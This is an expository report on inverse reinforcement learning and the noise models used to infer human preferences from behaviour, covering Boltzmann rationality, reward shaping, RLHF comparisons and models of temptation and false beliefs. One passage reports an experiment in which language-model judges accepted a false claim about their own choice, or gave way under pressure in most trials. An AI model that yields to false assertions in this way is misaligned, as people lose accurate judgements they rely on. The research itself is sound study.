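# Noise models of human bias in learning from demonstrations, and why they cannot be chosen automatically

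## Inferring what people want from what they do

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means working out what someone wants from a record of what they did. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a numerical reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns as much of it as possible. IRL starts from the behaviour and looks for the reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) points out that the data contain situations, actions and what followed, but never the reward. An economist who watches workers choose between job offers has data of this kind, as does an engineer who records expert helicopter pilots.

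Rudolf Kalman studied essentially the same problem in 1964 under the name inverse optimal control, and Stuart Russell introduced IRL to machine learning in 1998. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) then derived three methods for solving it. Rawat and Rust (2026) write in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the largest published application they know of is in Google Maps, where engineers inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

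People make mistakes, so inferring what they want from what they do also requires a noise model, a rule for how someone with given wants behaves. Two systems that observe the same person but use different noise models can reach opposite conclusions about what that person wants.

### A walk to lunch

Suppose a woman leaves home for lunch. She can eat at a donut shop one block away, or walk two blocks, by way of a corner, to a vegetarian café. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) used a larger version of this example, with several restaurants on a grid of streets.

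She is the demonstrator, the person whose behaviour the system learns from. A *state* is a description of the situation, which here is whether she is at home, at the corner, in the donut shop or in the café. An *action* is something she can do in a state, such as walking to the corner. A *transition* is the step from one state to the next, and the transition function gives the probability of each next state after each action. On this map every step succeeds, but if she took a bus that might not come, the next state would be uncertain.

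A *reward function* r assigns a number to each state and action, and represents what she wants. In the general form, r(s,a,s'), the number can also depend on the resulting state s'. Suppose a café meal adds 10 to her reward, a donut adds 6, and each block of walking subtracts 1. Going from home into the donut shop then gives a reward of 5, walking to the corner gives −1, and going from the corner to the café gives 9. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards; here it is 0.9 per step. Together, the states, actions, transitions, rewards and discount form a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

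A *policy* is a rule giving the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. Its *value* is the average discounted reward it earns from a given starting state. From home, the café route has a value of −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1 and the donut shop a value of 5, so her best policy leads to the café. The value of a single action is the reward it earns immediately plus the discounted value of acting in the best way afterwards. *Regret* is how much less reward a policy earns than the best policy would, measured by the true reward function. A system that wrongly inferred that she preferred donuts and steered her to the nearer shop would cause a regret of 7.1 − 5 = 2.1.

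A copy of her route would be useless in a town with a different map, but knowing that she prefers the café to the donut shop would still help. Copying also repeats her mistakes, while a system that knows what she wanted can look for a better route.

### The inference and its middle term

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state the IRL problem roughly as follows. An unknown reward function has given rise to a policy in some environment. The system observes the policy and has to find a reward function as close as possible to the true one. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat this as Bayesian inference, the standard way of revising beliefs in the light of evidence:

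P(reward | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | reward) × P(reward)

The prior, P(reward), is how plausible each reward function was before the system saw any behaviour, and the posterior, P(reward | behaviour), is how plausible it is afterwards. The middle term, P(behaviour | reward), is the probability that a person with a given reward function would act as the demonstrator did. To compute it for a series of choices, Bajgar and colleagues multiply the probabilities of the individual choices. The probabilities of events in the environment, such as whether the bus comes, are the same under every candidate reward function, so they cancel and leave only the noise model in the middle term.

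Skalse and Abate call this a "behavioural model". Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write it as a *planner*, a function p that maps a reward function r to a policy π = p(r). The planner contains all of a person's rationality and biases. The simplest planner always returns the best policy. The most common alternative, Boltzmann rationality, makes higher-value actions more probable.

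An example with made-up numbers shows how much depends on this term. Suppose the system considers two hypotheses, that the woman prefers the café or that she prefers donuts, and gives them equal prior probability. It then sees her walk into the donut shop once.

| Noise model | P(donut shop), if she prefers the café | P(donut shop), if she prefers donuts | Posterior probability that she prefers the café |
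|---|---|---|---|
| She slips at random on one walk in ten | 0.1 | 0.9 | 10% |
| The nearby donuts often tempt her | 0.6 | 0.9 | 40% |
| She always takes the worse option | 1 | 0 | 100% |

Every row has the same prior and the same observation. The planner that always takes the worse option is an absurd model of a person, but it is consistent with the visit to the donut shop. We reject it because of what we already believe about people.

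Nor can a system avoid the choice by staying undecided between planners. It would then have to average over them, and Armstrong and Mindermann write out the average:

P(π | r) = Σ P(π | r, p) × P(p), summed over all planners p

The sum needs P(p), a prior probability for each planner. Without one the middle term is undefined and the inference cannot start.

### Random error and systematic bias

A noise model has to cover two kinds of mistake, one of which is random. The woman might misread a street sign on her way to the café and end up at the donut shop, or make a similar mistake another day and walk past the donut shop when she wanted to go there. These errors don't consistently favor either place, so they average out over many lunches. If she prefers the café and makes a mistake on one walk in ten, she will still go there for about ninety of a hundred lunches, which makes her preference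 clear.

A systematic bias is a deviation from the best action that recurs in the same direction. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model that treats the smoking as a preference will predict tomorrow's behaviour very well but be wrong about what the person values. Accurate prediction is therefore weak evidence that a system has correctly inferred what a person wants.

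More data can make this worse. Suppose the woman prefers the café, but the smell of donuts draws her in on 60 lunches out of 100. A system that assumes she slips at random on one walk in ten treats each visit as nine-to-one evidence that she prefers the place she went. Donut visits outnumber café visits by 20, so the system calculates odds of 9²⁰, about 10¹⁹ to one, that she prefers donuts. If the system instead uses the noise model that includes temptation, from the second row of the table, the same hundred lunches yield odds of roughly 3 × 10¹³ to one that she prefers the café, because a donut lover would almost never have gone to the café 40 times. A strong bias therefore need not ruin the inference if the noise model describes it.

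Most IRL methods leave such biases out. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) says they usually assume optimal behaviour plus decision noise. A similar concern applies to training language models, where developers fit a reward function to people's judgements of which of two answers is better. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues from earlier work on mislabelled data that neural networks can often tolerate a good deal of random mislabelling, but that a shift pushing many judgements the same way passes into the learned reward. Collecting more judgements does not reliably remove this shift.

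### What a perfect demonstrator leaves open

Even if the system correctly assumed that the woman never made a mistake, her behaviour would fit many reward functions. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that a constant reward function, such as zero everywhere, makes all behaviour equally good, including hers. To avoid such answers, Ng and Russell's algorithms look for a reward function that separates the observed action from the next best one by as wide a margin as possible, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) explains. Her behaviour may also not reveal how strong a preference is. She would walk to the café for any meal worth more than about 7.7, so the system cannot tell from her walk whether the meal is worth 8 or 80.

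Rescaling is the simplest source of ambiguity. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change the ranking of policies. For example, doubling turns 7.1 and 5 into 14.2 and 10, and the café still ranks higher.

*Potential shaping* is less obvious. Choose any function Φ, the potential, that gives a number to each state, with zero for states in which the process has ended. Then define a new reward function:

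r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Each step's reward now includes a bonus for the potential of the state it leads to and a penalty for the potential of the state it leaves. On the lunch map, the potential Φ is 10 at the corner and zero everywhere else.

| Step | Original reward r | Shaped reward r' |
|---|---|---|
| Home to donut shop | 5 | 5 |
| Home to corner | −1 | −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 |
| Corner to café | 9 | 9 − 10 = −1 |
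| Corner to home | −1 | −1 − 10 = −11 |

r' is a bizarre description of the woman, since it means she loves standing on the corner and mildly dislikes arriving at the café. But the café route is still worth 8 + 0.9 × (−1) = 7.1, and the donut shop is still worth 5.

This works for any potential. The discounted bonus for reaching a state cancels the penalty for leaving it one step later. Along a whole path, everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), the penalty for leaving the starting state, which is the same for every policy that starts there, so the differences between policies don't change. Without discounting, the added rewards around any closed loop sum to zero, so an agent gains nothing by going in circles (Brown University course slides, 2024). In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, and that no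 other change to the rewards, apart from positive rescaling, is guaranteed to do so without further assumptions about the environment.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, sensibly treat the ambiguity as harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in use. The reward functions r and r' meet this condition for a system that has to choose good actions on the same map. Skalse and Abate prove a general version. If the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational, and the system is built on that assumption, then with enough data the learned reward function ranks all policies as the true one does. The ranking holds for the transitions and discount under which the system learned. But r' is still misleading for anyone who reads the reward function as an account of the woman's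 motives.

Two reward functions that are indistinguishable from behavior in one environment can lead to different choices in another. If the discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.5, later rewards count for much less. Under r, the café route is then worth −1 + 0.5 × 9 = 3.5, so the donut shop, at 5, becomes the better choice. Under r', the café route is worth 8 + 0.5 × (−1) = 7.5 and is still the better choice.

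New transitions cause a different problem. Suppose a footbridge opens, and the first step towards the corner now ends at the café. Nobody could make that transition before, so the old lunches give no evidence about its reward, and a learned r(s,a,s') could assign it any value. Skalse and Abate show that after any change in the transitions, however slight, two reward functions that fitted the old data equally well can be as far apart as their distance measure allows. The same is true of a change in the discount, except in environments where actions don't affect what happens next.

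These worst-case results rule out a guarantee of successful transfer, though a particular system may still transfer well. They also qualify one of the main arguments for inferring rewards. Ng and Russell, as quoted in The Gradient, called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". How transferable it is depends on which of the many reward functions that fit the demonstrations the algorithm returns. The reassuring result for an unchanged environment holds only if the demonstrator behaves as the noise model assumes, which Skalse and Abate themselves call unrealistic.

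## Boltzmann rationality, the standard noise model

Boltzmann rationality describes people who usually choose the better option and who make cheap mistakes more often than expensive ones. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, call it the most popular stochastic model in reward inference. Its formula is

P(a|s) ∝ exp(βQ(s,a))

Q(s,a) is the value of action a in state s, and the rationality parameter β sets how strongly the choice depends on that value. The probability of each action is its exp(βQ) divided by the sum of exp(βQ) over all available actions.

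With two actions, only the gap between their values matters. The table gives the probability of choosing the better action when the two are worth 2 and 1, and on the walk to lunch, where the café route is worth 7.1 and the donut shop 5.

| β | Values 2 and 1 | Values 7.1 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 89% |
| 3 | 95% | 99.8% |

Doubling every reward and halving β leaves all these probabilities unchanged, so choices alone can't distinguish a careful person with mild preferences from a careless person with strong ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that estimating β requires some choices that people made under a known reward function.

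### From Luce's choice rule to inverse planning

The formula goes back to the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, who assumed in 1959 that the odds between two options don't depend on which other options are available. Someone who picks a café twice as often as a donut shop still does so after a noodle bar opens, though she may visit both less often. It follows that each option has a weight, and that the probability of choosing it is its share of the total weight. Writing the weights as exp(βQ) gives Boltzmann rationality. Economists use the same rule extensively under the name multinomial logit, as Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024) note in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*. The rule also describes people who misjudge each option by an independent random amount and then take the one that looks best, provided the errors follow the double exponential distribution, a bell-like curve.

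Luce's assumption fails when options are near copies of each other. Suppose the woman is equally likely to choose the café or the donut shop, and an identical donut shop opens next door. Under the rule, she now eats a third of her lunches at each of the three places, so the café's share falls from a half to a third even though the new shop offers her nothing new.

Luce's rule covers single choices, but a plan, such as a walk through a town, is a series of them. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) applied the rule to plans, building on the earlier *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe). A planning algorithm works out the expected effort of reaching a given goal after each possible step. The Boltzmann formula converts those values into a probability for each step, and Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each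 goal from the steps someone took. The three psychologists wanted to explain how people read each other's intentions, but a machine can make the same calculation.

### Scoring whole routes

Maximum-entropy IRL applies the exponential rule to complete routes. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed it to learn the preferences of taxi drivers. They described each route by its features, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and took its reward to be a weighted sum of them. Many probability distributions over routes have the same average features as the drivers' real trips. Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the highest entropy, which is the most spread out and so adds no preference beyond what the averages require. That distribution has the form

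P(route) ∝ exp(reward of route)

The model has no separate β because the feature weights absorb it. The algorithm learns the weights by raising the weight of any feature that is more common in the drivers' routes than in the model's predictions, and lowering the weight of any that is less common, until the frequencies match.

A small road network shows how this differs from scoring single actions. Suppose a driver can take three equally good routes from A to B. One is a direct road, and the other two share a road out of A before they fork. Because the two roads out of A are equally good, the action-based model gives each 50%, so the direct route gets 50% and the other two routes get 25% each. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a third. Ziebart and colleagues call the action-based result label bias, and point out that it can make the best policy less probable than a worse one.

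The two models can use the same formula if Q is defined differently. If β = 1 and each route beyond the fork has value v, the ordinary value of reaching the fork is also v, since the driver will take only one of the two equally good routes. Its "soft" value is ln(eᵛ + eᵛ) = v + ln 2, which counts both. The extra ln 2 makes the driver twice as likely to head for the fork as to take the third route, so each of the three routes has a probability of one third. But soft values bring back the problem of the second donut shop. If a road splits around a traffic island, the model counts two routes where a driver would see one.

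Ziebart and colleagues compared the models on GPS records of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. The most likely route under the maximum-entropy model shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, against 77.3% for the action-based model and 72.4% for a model that always predicts the fastest route. The maximum-entropy model's gain over the action-based model was small in matched distance, but it made the drivers' actual routes nearly three times as probable on average (by geometric mean) as the action-based model did.

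Scoring whole routes is exact only when each action has just one possible result. A passenger can decide to wait for a bus but can't choose whether it comes. For uncertain environments, Ziebart and colleagues used an approximation that assumes chance has little effect on behaviour.

Maximum entropy also supports the Boltzmann model. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, consider a person who settles for an average reward within some margin of the best. If that is all a modeller knows, the most spread-out distribution that fits is the Boltzmann one, and a smaller margin means a larger β. In the lunch example, β = 1 corresponds to an average loss of about 0.23 per lunch. The argument is sound, but we often know more about people than their average loss, such as that the smell of donuts biases them towards donuts. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond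 Preferences in AI Alignment*, acknowledge the model's practical and theoretical appeal but conclude that inferring human preferences accurately requires richer models of limited rationality.

### What the rule infers from mistakes

To infer a reward, a system runs the formula backwards. The logarithm of the odds between two actions equals β times the gap in their values, so

gap = ln(P(donut shop) / P(café)) / β

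Suppose the woman goes to the donut shop on two lunches out of three. The odds are 2 to 1, so with β = 1 the system infers that going there is worth ln 2, or about 0.69, more to her than going to the café. If the system were also told that a café meal is worth 10 to her and that each block of walking subtracts 1, it would infer that a donut is worth about 8.8, when the true value is 6.

This calculation uses only the frequencies, so the inferred gap is ln 2 whether she really prefers donuts, is giving in to the smell, or wrongly believes that the café is closed on most days. Changing β doesn't fix the error. Setting β = 3 shrinks the gap to 0.23, but every positive β ranks the more frequent choice higher.

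### Sparse noise

A single careless choice can also distort the result, because the Boltzmann model assumes that large mistakes are extremely rare. With β = 1, the odds against choosing an option that is worse by 10 are about 22,000 to 1. If someone does choose it, the system will change its estimate of the reward a great deal to make that choice more probable. One remedy is to give every choice a fixed chance of being random. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a version in which people follow the Boltzmann rule 90% of the time and choose completely at random otherwise.

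Zheng, Liu and Ni (2014), in *Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise*, go further and estimate which actions are unreliable. They had taxi drivers in mind, most of whom take efficient routes while a few are inexperienced or make detours to raise the fare. Such noise is sparse, meaning that most behaviour is close to optimal and a small part is badly wrong. In their model, each demonstrated action has its own reliability α, between 0 and 1, in place of a shared β. They write α as exp(−γ²) and give γ a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero that keeps most reliabilities near 1 and long tails that let a few fall close to 0. The algorithm alternates between estimating each action's reliability under the current reward function and re-estimating the reward function with less weight on unreliable actions.

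In simulations where Zheng and colleagues made 10% of the trajectories anomalous, this method recovered the true rewards more accurately than Bayesian IRL with a single fixed reliability. When trained on taxi trips from Shenzhen, 10% of which were obvious detours or drives without a passenger, it also predicted ordinary passenger trips better than the fixed-reliability method did.

The method depends on most of the behaviour being sound. When the woman goes to the donut shop on two lunches out of three, her café visits are the minority, so an algorithm looking for a few outliers is more likely to discount them than her donut shop visits.

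Lapses may also cluster in time, as when someone stops paying attention for a while. *A generalized method for dynamic noise inference in modeling sequential decision-making* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2023) models this with a hidden switch between an attentive state and one in which choices are random. The switch significantly improved the fit to mouse behaviour in a foraging task but made no significant difference in three datasets of human choices, so the case for adding it to models of people is still weak.

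### Comparing answers from language models

When developers of language models fit a reward function, or reward model, to raters' comparisons of two answers, they usually use a formula called Bradley-Terry:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

This is the Boltzmann rule with two options and β = 1. An answer with a reward of 2 beats one with a reward of 1 in 73% of comparisons, as in the first table. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. Jeon and colleagues extend the rule to many other kinds of feedback, including physical corrections to a robot's movement, by treating each as a choice from a set of alternatives.

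The backwards calculation also applies to reward models. If raters pick the longer of two equally good answers two times in three, the model learns to score the longer one ln 2 higher. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) observes that standard methods treat β as a fixed measure of overall noise and proposes adjusting it for each comparison.

### Fitting β to people

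Many researchers set β to 1. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested whether measuring it would help. They simulated people navigating a grid of coloured cells, where the colours determine the reward, and giving three types of feedback: demonstrations, comparisons between two trajectories, and emergency stops, which interrupt a robot's planned path. To calibrate β, the researchers first gave each simulated person four known reward functions in turn, collected five pieces of feedback on each, and found the β that made the feedback most probable. They then used that β to infer an unknown reward function from five new pieces of feedback.

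When the feedback was very noisy, the fitted β led to much lower regret than the default of 1, and did about as well as the true β. Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it, so Ghosal and colleagues recommend erring on the low side. To see why, suppose the woman in the lunch example, whose true values are 7.1 and 5, goes to the donut shop once by mistake. Under her true reward function, this has a probability of 11% if β is 1, but only 0.2% if β is 3. A system that overestimates her rationality therefore treats one mistake as strong evidence against her true reward function. A system that underestimates her rationality learns more slowly and stays uncertain for longer, and at β = 0 it learns nothing.

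In later simulations, the people had systematic biases. Some were short-sighted, some cared mainly about the most intense moment of an experience, and others were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen next. For the first two biases, a fitted β still led to lower regret than the default, even though no value of β describes such people correctly. For optimism, it brought no improvement. A system that knew the exact form of the bias often did far better than one with a fitted β.

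The best value of β for short-sighted people was nearly the same whatever they wanted, so a value calibrated on one reward function carried over to others. It varied more for optimistic people. Even a stable β did not ensure that the system could identify the true reward. When people were extremely short-sighted, the Boltzmann model could reproduce their behaviour closely, but nearly all the candidate reward functions fitted equally well. Fitting β probably helps mainly by making the system less confident in what it infers from misleading behaviour, since β contains no information about the direction of the bias.

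β also affects which questions a system should ask. Demonstrations were the most informative feedback from highly rational people, but comparisons were better when people made many mistakes. A careless demonstrator can wander off in many uninformative directions, whereas a comparison offers only two options, and the system can pick both of them.

Ghosal and colleagues found similar results in a study with seven real users. They made demonstrations difficult by adding slippery controls, and fitting β improved what the system learned from those demonstrations. Fitting β made little difference for comparisons, which the users answered almost perfectly. The study is weak evidence because it had only seven users and a toy task. The calibration would also be hard to do in ordinary life, because it requires people to pursue a goal the researcher has chosen.

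### Raters who don't notice a swap

All of these methods assume that a person has stable preferences and that noise affects how those preferences turn into choices. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) challenges this assumption for the comparisons that developers use to train language models. Fifty online raters each compared 20 pairs of answers and explained some of their choices. On four trials per person, the page that asked for an explanation showed the answer the rater had rejected, labelled as the one they had selected. Raters did not report the swap in 91% of the 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 never reported one. Psychologists call this choice blindness, and had previously found it when people chose between photographs of faces.

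Wu also tested 15 language models as judges, among them GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which are well behind today's best. After each judge had chosen an answer and given its reasons, Wu calmly told it that it had chosen the other one. Nine of the 15 almost never accepted this false claim, and the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of trials. Some judges relied on seeing their own reasons to reject the claim. When Wu had the judges state only their choice, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, though six judges still almost never accepted the claim. When Wu instead said that the other answer was better and asked the judge to reconsider, the median judge gave way in 91% of trials.

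In a third experiment, Wu trained two small reward models on about 160,000 comparisons after swapping a random share of the labels. The average gap in reward between the preferred and the rejected answer halved when 16.3% of labels were wrong for one model and 32.6% for the other. The smaller model's accuracy, the measure developers usually watch, fell by less than one percentage point when 10% of labels were wrong.

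The shrinking gap is roughly what the Boltzmann formula predicts. If raters prefer an answer 95% of the time, the formula gives a gap of 2.9. Randomly swapping 16.3% of the labels lowers the preference to 80% and the gap to 1.4, but the same answer still scores higher. Errors that cluster are more harmful. When Wu swapped the 30% of pairs with the narrowest gaps, where raters are presumably least sure, the reward signal almost disappeared.

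The swap experiment is weaker evidence against stable wants than the 91% figure makes it seem. Wu swapped the answers after the raters had chosen, and a real training pipeline would have recorded the original choice. Someone can forget which of two unfamiliar texts they picked and still pick the same one next week. Testing stability directly would require showing people the same pairs twice, which Wu leaves to future work. The explanations are some evidence of a lasting preference, because 34.5% described the answer the rater had originally chosen, even though the page showed the other, while 21% described the substitute.

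Wu's raters also agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time. Stable preferences with heavy noise would produce this figure. If everyone shared the same preferences and picked the better answer two times in three, two people would agree on 5/9 of the pairs, or 56%. The same figure could equally come from people who want different things.

Other findings that Wu cites undermine the premise more. In one experiment, people chose between faces, and those who accepted a swapped face as their own choice carried the false preference into later choices. In another, changes in wording and display shifted which answers raters preferred. If the way a question is asked changes what people want, or what they say they want, the resulting errors are systematic bias, not noise.

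### What one parameter cannot express

A value of β specifies how often someone makes mistakes that lose a given amount of reward, but not what kind of mistakes they are. Chan and colleagues make this precise by breaking planning into parts. A planner predicts what each action will lead to, assigns rewards to the results, discounts the later ones and picks the action with the highest total. Boltzmann rationality changes only the final step. Short-sightedness changes the discount, optimism changes the predictions, and loss aversion changes the rewards. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) adds that Boltzmann rationality "is not itself a model of learning or exploration", so it doesn't distinguish a beginner who is still trying things out from a careless expert.

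A low β can compensate for a model's lack of the right explanation. Baker and colleagues showed 16 people a dot moving through a maze, asked which of three goals it was heading for, and compared the answers with several models. One model assumed a single fixed goal, so it could explain a detour only as noise. It matched people's judgements best with β at 0.5, with a correlation of 0.82. Another model, which allowed the goal to change along the way, worked best with β at 2, with a correlation of 0.97. In a second experiment, people judged earlier points on a path after seeing all of it, and the correlations were 0.57 for the fixed-goal model and 0.95 for the changing-goal model. Much of what the fixed-goal model treated as noise looked to observers like a change of goal, but the experiments measured only how observers interpret movement, so they don't reveal why real people take detours.

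The Boltzmann model also handles repeated errors poorly. It draws each action separately, so a person who turns the wrong way once is no more likely to do so again. In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) instead assign probabilities to whole policies, which lets a system learn from a person's first few mistakes and predict that they will recur. They found that this predicted human behaviour better. They also warn that if Boltzmann rationality can't explain what people do when the reward is known, it can't recover the right reward from their behaviour when the reward is unknown.

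The woman who eats donuts on two lunches out of three is such a case. Suppose a calibration revealed her true values, 7.1 for the café and 5 for the donut shop, and the system then fitted β to her lunches. Any positive β predicts that she chooses the café more often, so the closest fit is β = 0, which models her as choosing at random. The system would then no longer conclude that she prefers donuts, but it would also learn nothing from her lunches.

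## Modelling temptation and false beliefs

A system can recognise a donut lunch as a lapse only if its noise model describes how temptation works. Evans and colleagues built such a model for demonstrators who discount the future inconsistently and may have false beliefs. Their system infers a person's preferences, biases and beliefs together, from both the route she walks and where she eats.

### Hyperbolic discounting

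So far, each step of delay has multiplied a reward by the same factor γ. This is exponential discounting. Hyperbolic discounting instead multiplies a reward that is d steps away by

1 / (1 + kd)

where a larger k means more impatience. The factor drops steeply at first and then levels off. With k = 1 and time in days, waiting from today until tomorrow halves a reward, but waiting from day 30 until day 31 takes off only about 3%. Someone who discounts this way can therefore change her mind merely because time passes.

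| When the $100 is available | Value of $100 | Value of $110 a day later | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100/1 = 100 | 110/2 = 55 | $100 |
| In 30 days | 100/31 = 3.23 | 110/32 = 3.44 | $110 |

When day 30 arrives, the $100 is available at once and she takes it, against her earlier plan. With these numbers, her preference flips when the $100 is nine days away. An exponential discounter never flips, because each passing day changes both values by the same factor. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) cites a proof that only exponential discounting has this consistency, and extensive behavioural research in which hyperbolic discounting describes people better.

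### Naive and Sophisticated planners

A person's plan depends on both their discount curve and what they expect to do later. Following earlier work in economics, Evans and colleagues distinguish Naive agents, who expect their future selves to share their current preferences, from Sophisticated agents, who predict that they will be tempted.

They illustrate the difference with two walkers, Alice and Beth, in a town with a vegetarian café and two branches of a donut shop, D1 and D2. The shortest route to the café passes D2. To put made-up numbers on it, suppose that a café meal is worth 10 and a donut 6, as before, that walking costs nothing, and that k = 1 with each block counting as one step. Seen from home, the options are worth:

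| Destination | Blocks away | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|
| Café, past D2 | 9 | 10/10 = 1.00 |
| Café, by a detour | 10 | 10/11 = 0.91 |
| Donut shop D1 | 6 | 6/7 = 0.86 |
| Donut shop D2 | 7 | 6/8 = 0.75 |

Alice is Naive and sets off for the café by the shortest route. After six blocks she reaches a corner one block from D2 and three blocks from the café. The donut is now worth 6/2 = 3 and the café meal 10/4 = 2.5, so she goes to D2. Her route makes little sense whichever meal she prefers, since D1 was the closer donut shop and she never reached the café.

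Beth has the same wants but is Sophisticated. She foresees that the shortest route would end at D2, which is worth only 0.75 to her, so she takes the detour. Without a detour, she would go straight to D1. If a café meal were worth more than 12 to her, she would foresee that she could resist the donuts, so she would walk past D2.

Evans and colleagues express both planners with the same pair of equations. In this report's notation, they are

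P(a | s, d) ∝ exp(β × EU(s, a, d))

EU(s, a, d) = r(s, a) / (1 + kd) + average of EU(s', a', d + 1)

The top line is the Boltzmann rule. EU is the expected utility of an action, meaning its discounted value, and d is how far ahead the action lies. The average runs over the possible next states s' and next actions a'. The value of an action depends on what the agent expects to do next, which depends on the values of those later actions, and so on until the walk ends.

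The two types differ only in how they predict the next action a':

- Naive: a' follows P(a' | s', d + 1)
- Sophisticated: a' follows P(a' | s', 0)

At home, Alice evaluates the choice at the corner from six steps away, where the café is worth 1.00 and D2 0.75, so she predicts that she will walk on. Beth imagines standing at the corner with a delay of zero, where the donut is worth 3 and the café meal 2.5, so she predicts that she will give in. When either woman actually chooses, d is zero, so only Beth's prediction is right.

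*Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (2018) models temptation as a compromise between two systems in one person, each with its own rewards and discount rate. In the Sophisticated version, the person maximises V₂ + ψV₁, where V₁ and V₂ are the values of a plan to each system and ψ is the weight on System 1. Only System 2's rewards matter for the distant future, while both systems influence choices about the near future, so this model also produces reversals. But the model gives the person two reward functions, and someone has to decide whether System 1's rewards are part of what she wants. Hyperbolic discounting doesn't raise this question because it explains temptation by timing alone.

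### False beliefs

A walker can also end up in the wrong place because she is misinformed. If she heads for a noodle shop without knowing it has closed, her walk shows that she likes noodles, even though she doesn't get to eat any. A system that assumes she knew about the closure would miss this preference.

Evans and colleagues represent her beliefs as a probability for each possible state of the world, which she updates by Bayes' rule when she makes an observation o:

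P(s | o) ∝ P(s) × P(o | s)

Suppose she is 90% sure that the noodle shop is open, then sees from a distance that its windows are dark. If an open shop has dark windows one day in ten and a closed shop always does, her confidence falls to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.10), or 47%. She plans by averaging the value of each action over the states she considers possible, and accounts for what she may learn on the way. She can reason correctly and still walk to a shop that is closed.

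### Inferring wants, beliefs and biases together

The system has to infer five unknowns from the walk alone: the reward function, the walker's initial beliefs, the discount parameter k, the rationality parameter β and her type. The type specifies whether she discounts at all and, if so, whether she is Naive or Sophisticated. The system applies Bayes' rule to all five jointly, instead of only to the reward function.

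Evans and colleagues gave each restaurant two rewards, one on arrival and one a step later, so that a meal could be tempting at first and disappointing afterwards. They gave each unknown an independent uniform prior over a limited range. To compute the posterior, they divided each continuous unknown into a grid of values and evaluated every combination. They wrote the planner as a short program in WebPPL, a language for probabilistic models that can infer a program's likely inputs from its output. A researcher can add another bias by editing the planner, without changing the inference procedure.

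In the numerical example, suppose the system sees Alice walk to D2 and knows that she is Naive, that k = 1, that she makes no random errors and that a donut is worth 6. It can then infer that a café meal is worth between 8.6 and 12. If it were worth less, she would have gone straight to D1, and if it were worth more, she would have walked past D2. Evans and colleagues computed a posterior on their own map and got a similar result, that either her choices are very noisy or she is Naive and values the café somewhat more than the donut shop, but not much more.

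Beth's detour becomes ambiguous if it also leads towards a noodle shop that is closed. She may have been avoiding the donuts, or she may have wanted noodles and settled for the café when she found the shop shut. The system can't tell which from one walk, but it does learn how her beliefs and wants are linked. She probably likes noodles a great deal if she was confident that the shop was open, but the walk gives no information about how much she likes them if she knew it was closed.

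Evans and colleagues then gave the system three walks by the same person, who ate at the donut shop twice and at the café once. On the café walk she took Beth's detour. Their model gave a probability of 0.59 (±0.05) that she prefers the café, and this probability rose when they changed the prior to make very noisy choices less likely. A model without time inconsistency inferred that she prefers donuts and could explain the café visit only as noise, so its predictions of her future choices were very uncertain.

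This is a real change from the Boltzmann model of single choices, which always favours the more frequent option. The detour is unusual for a donut lover, while donut lunches are fairly normal for a café lover, who may give in to temptation or go straight to the donut shop when no safe route exists. Still, 0.59 is close to even odds, so a system that had to order her lunch on this evidence would do better to ask her.

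### Comparison with human judges

To find out whether such inferences are sensible, Evans and colleagues asked people to make them from the same maps. They ran three experiments.

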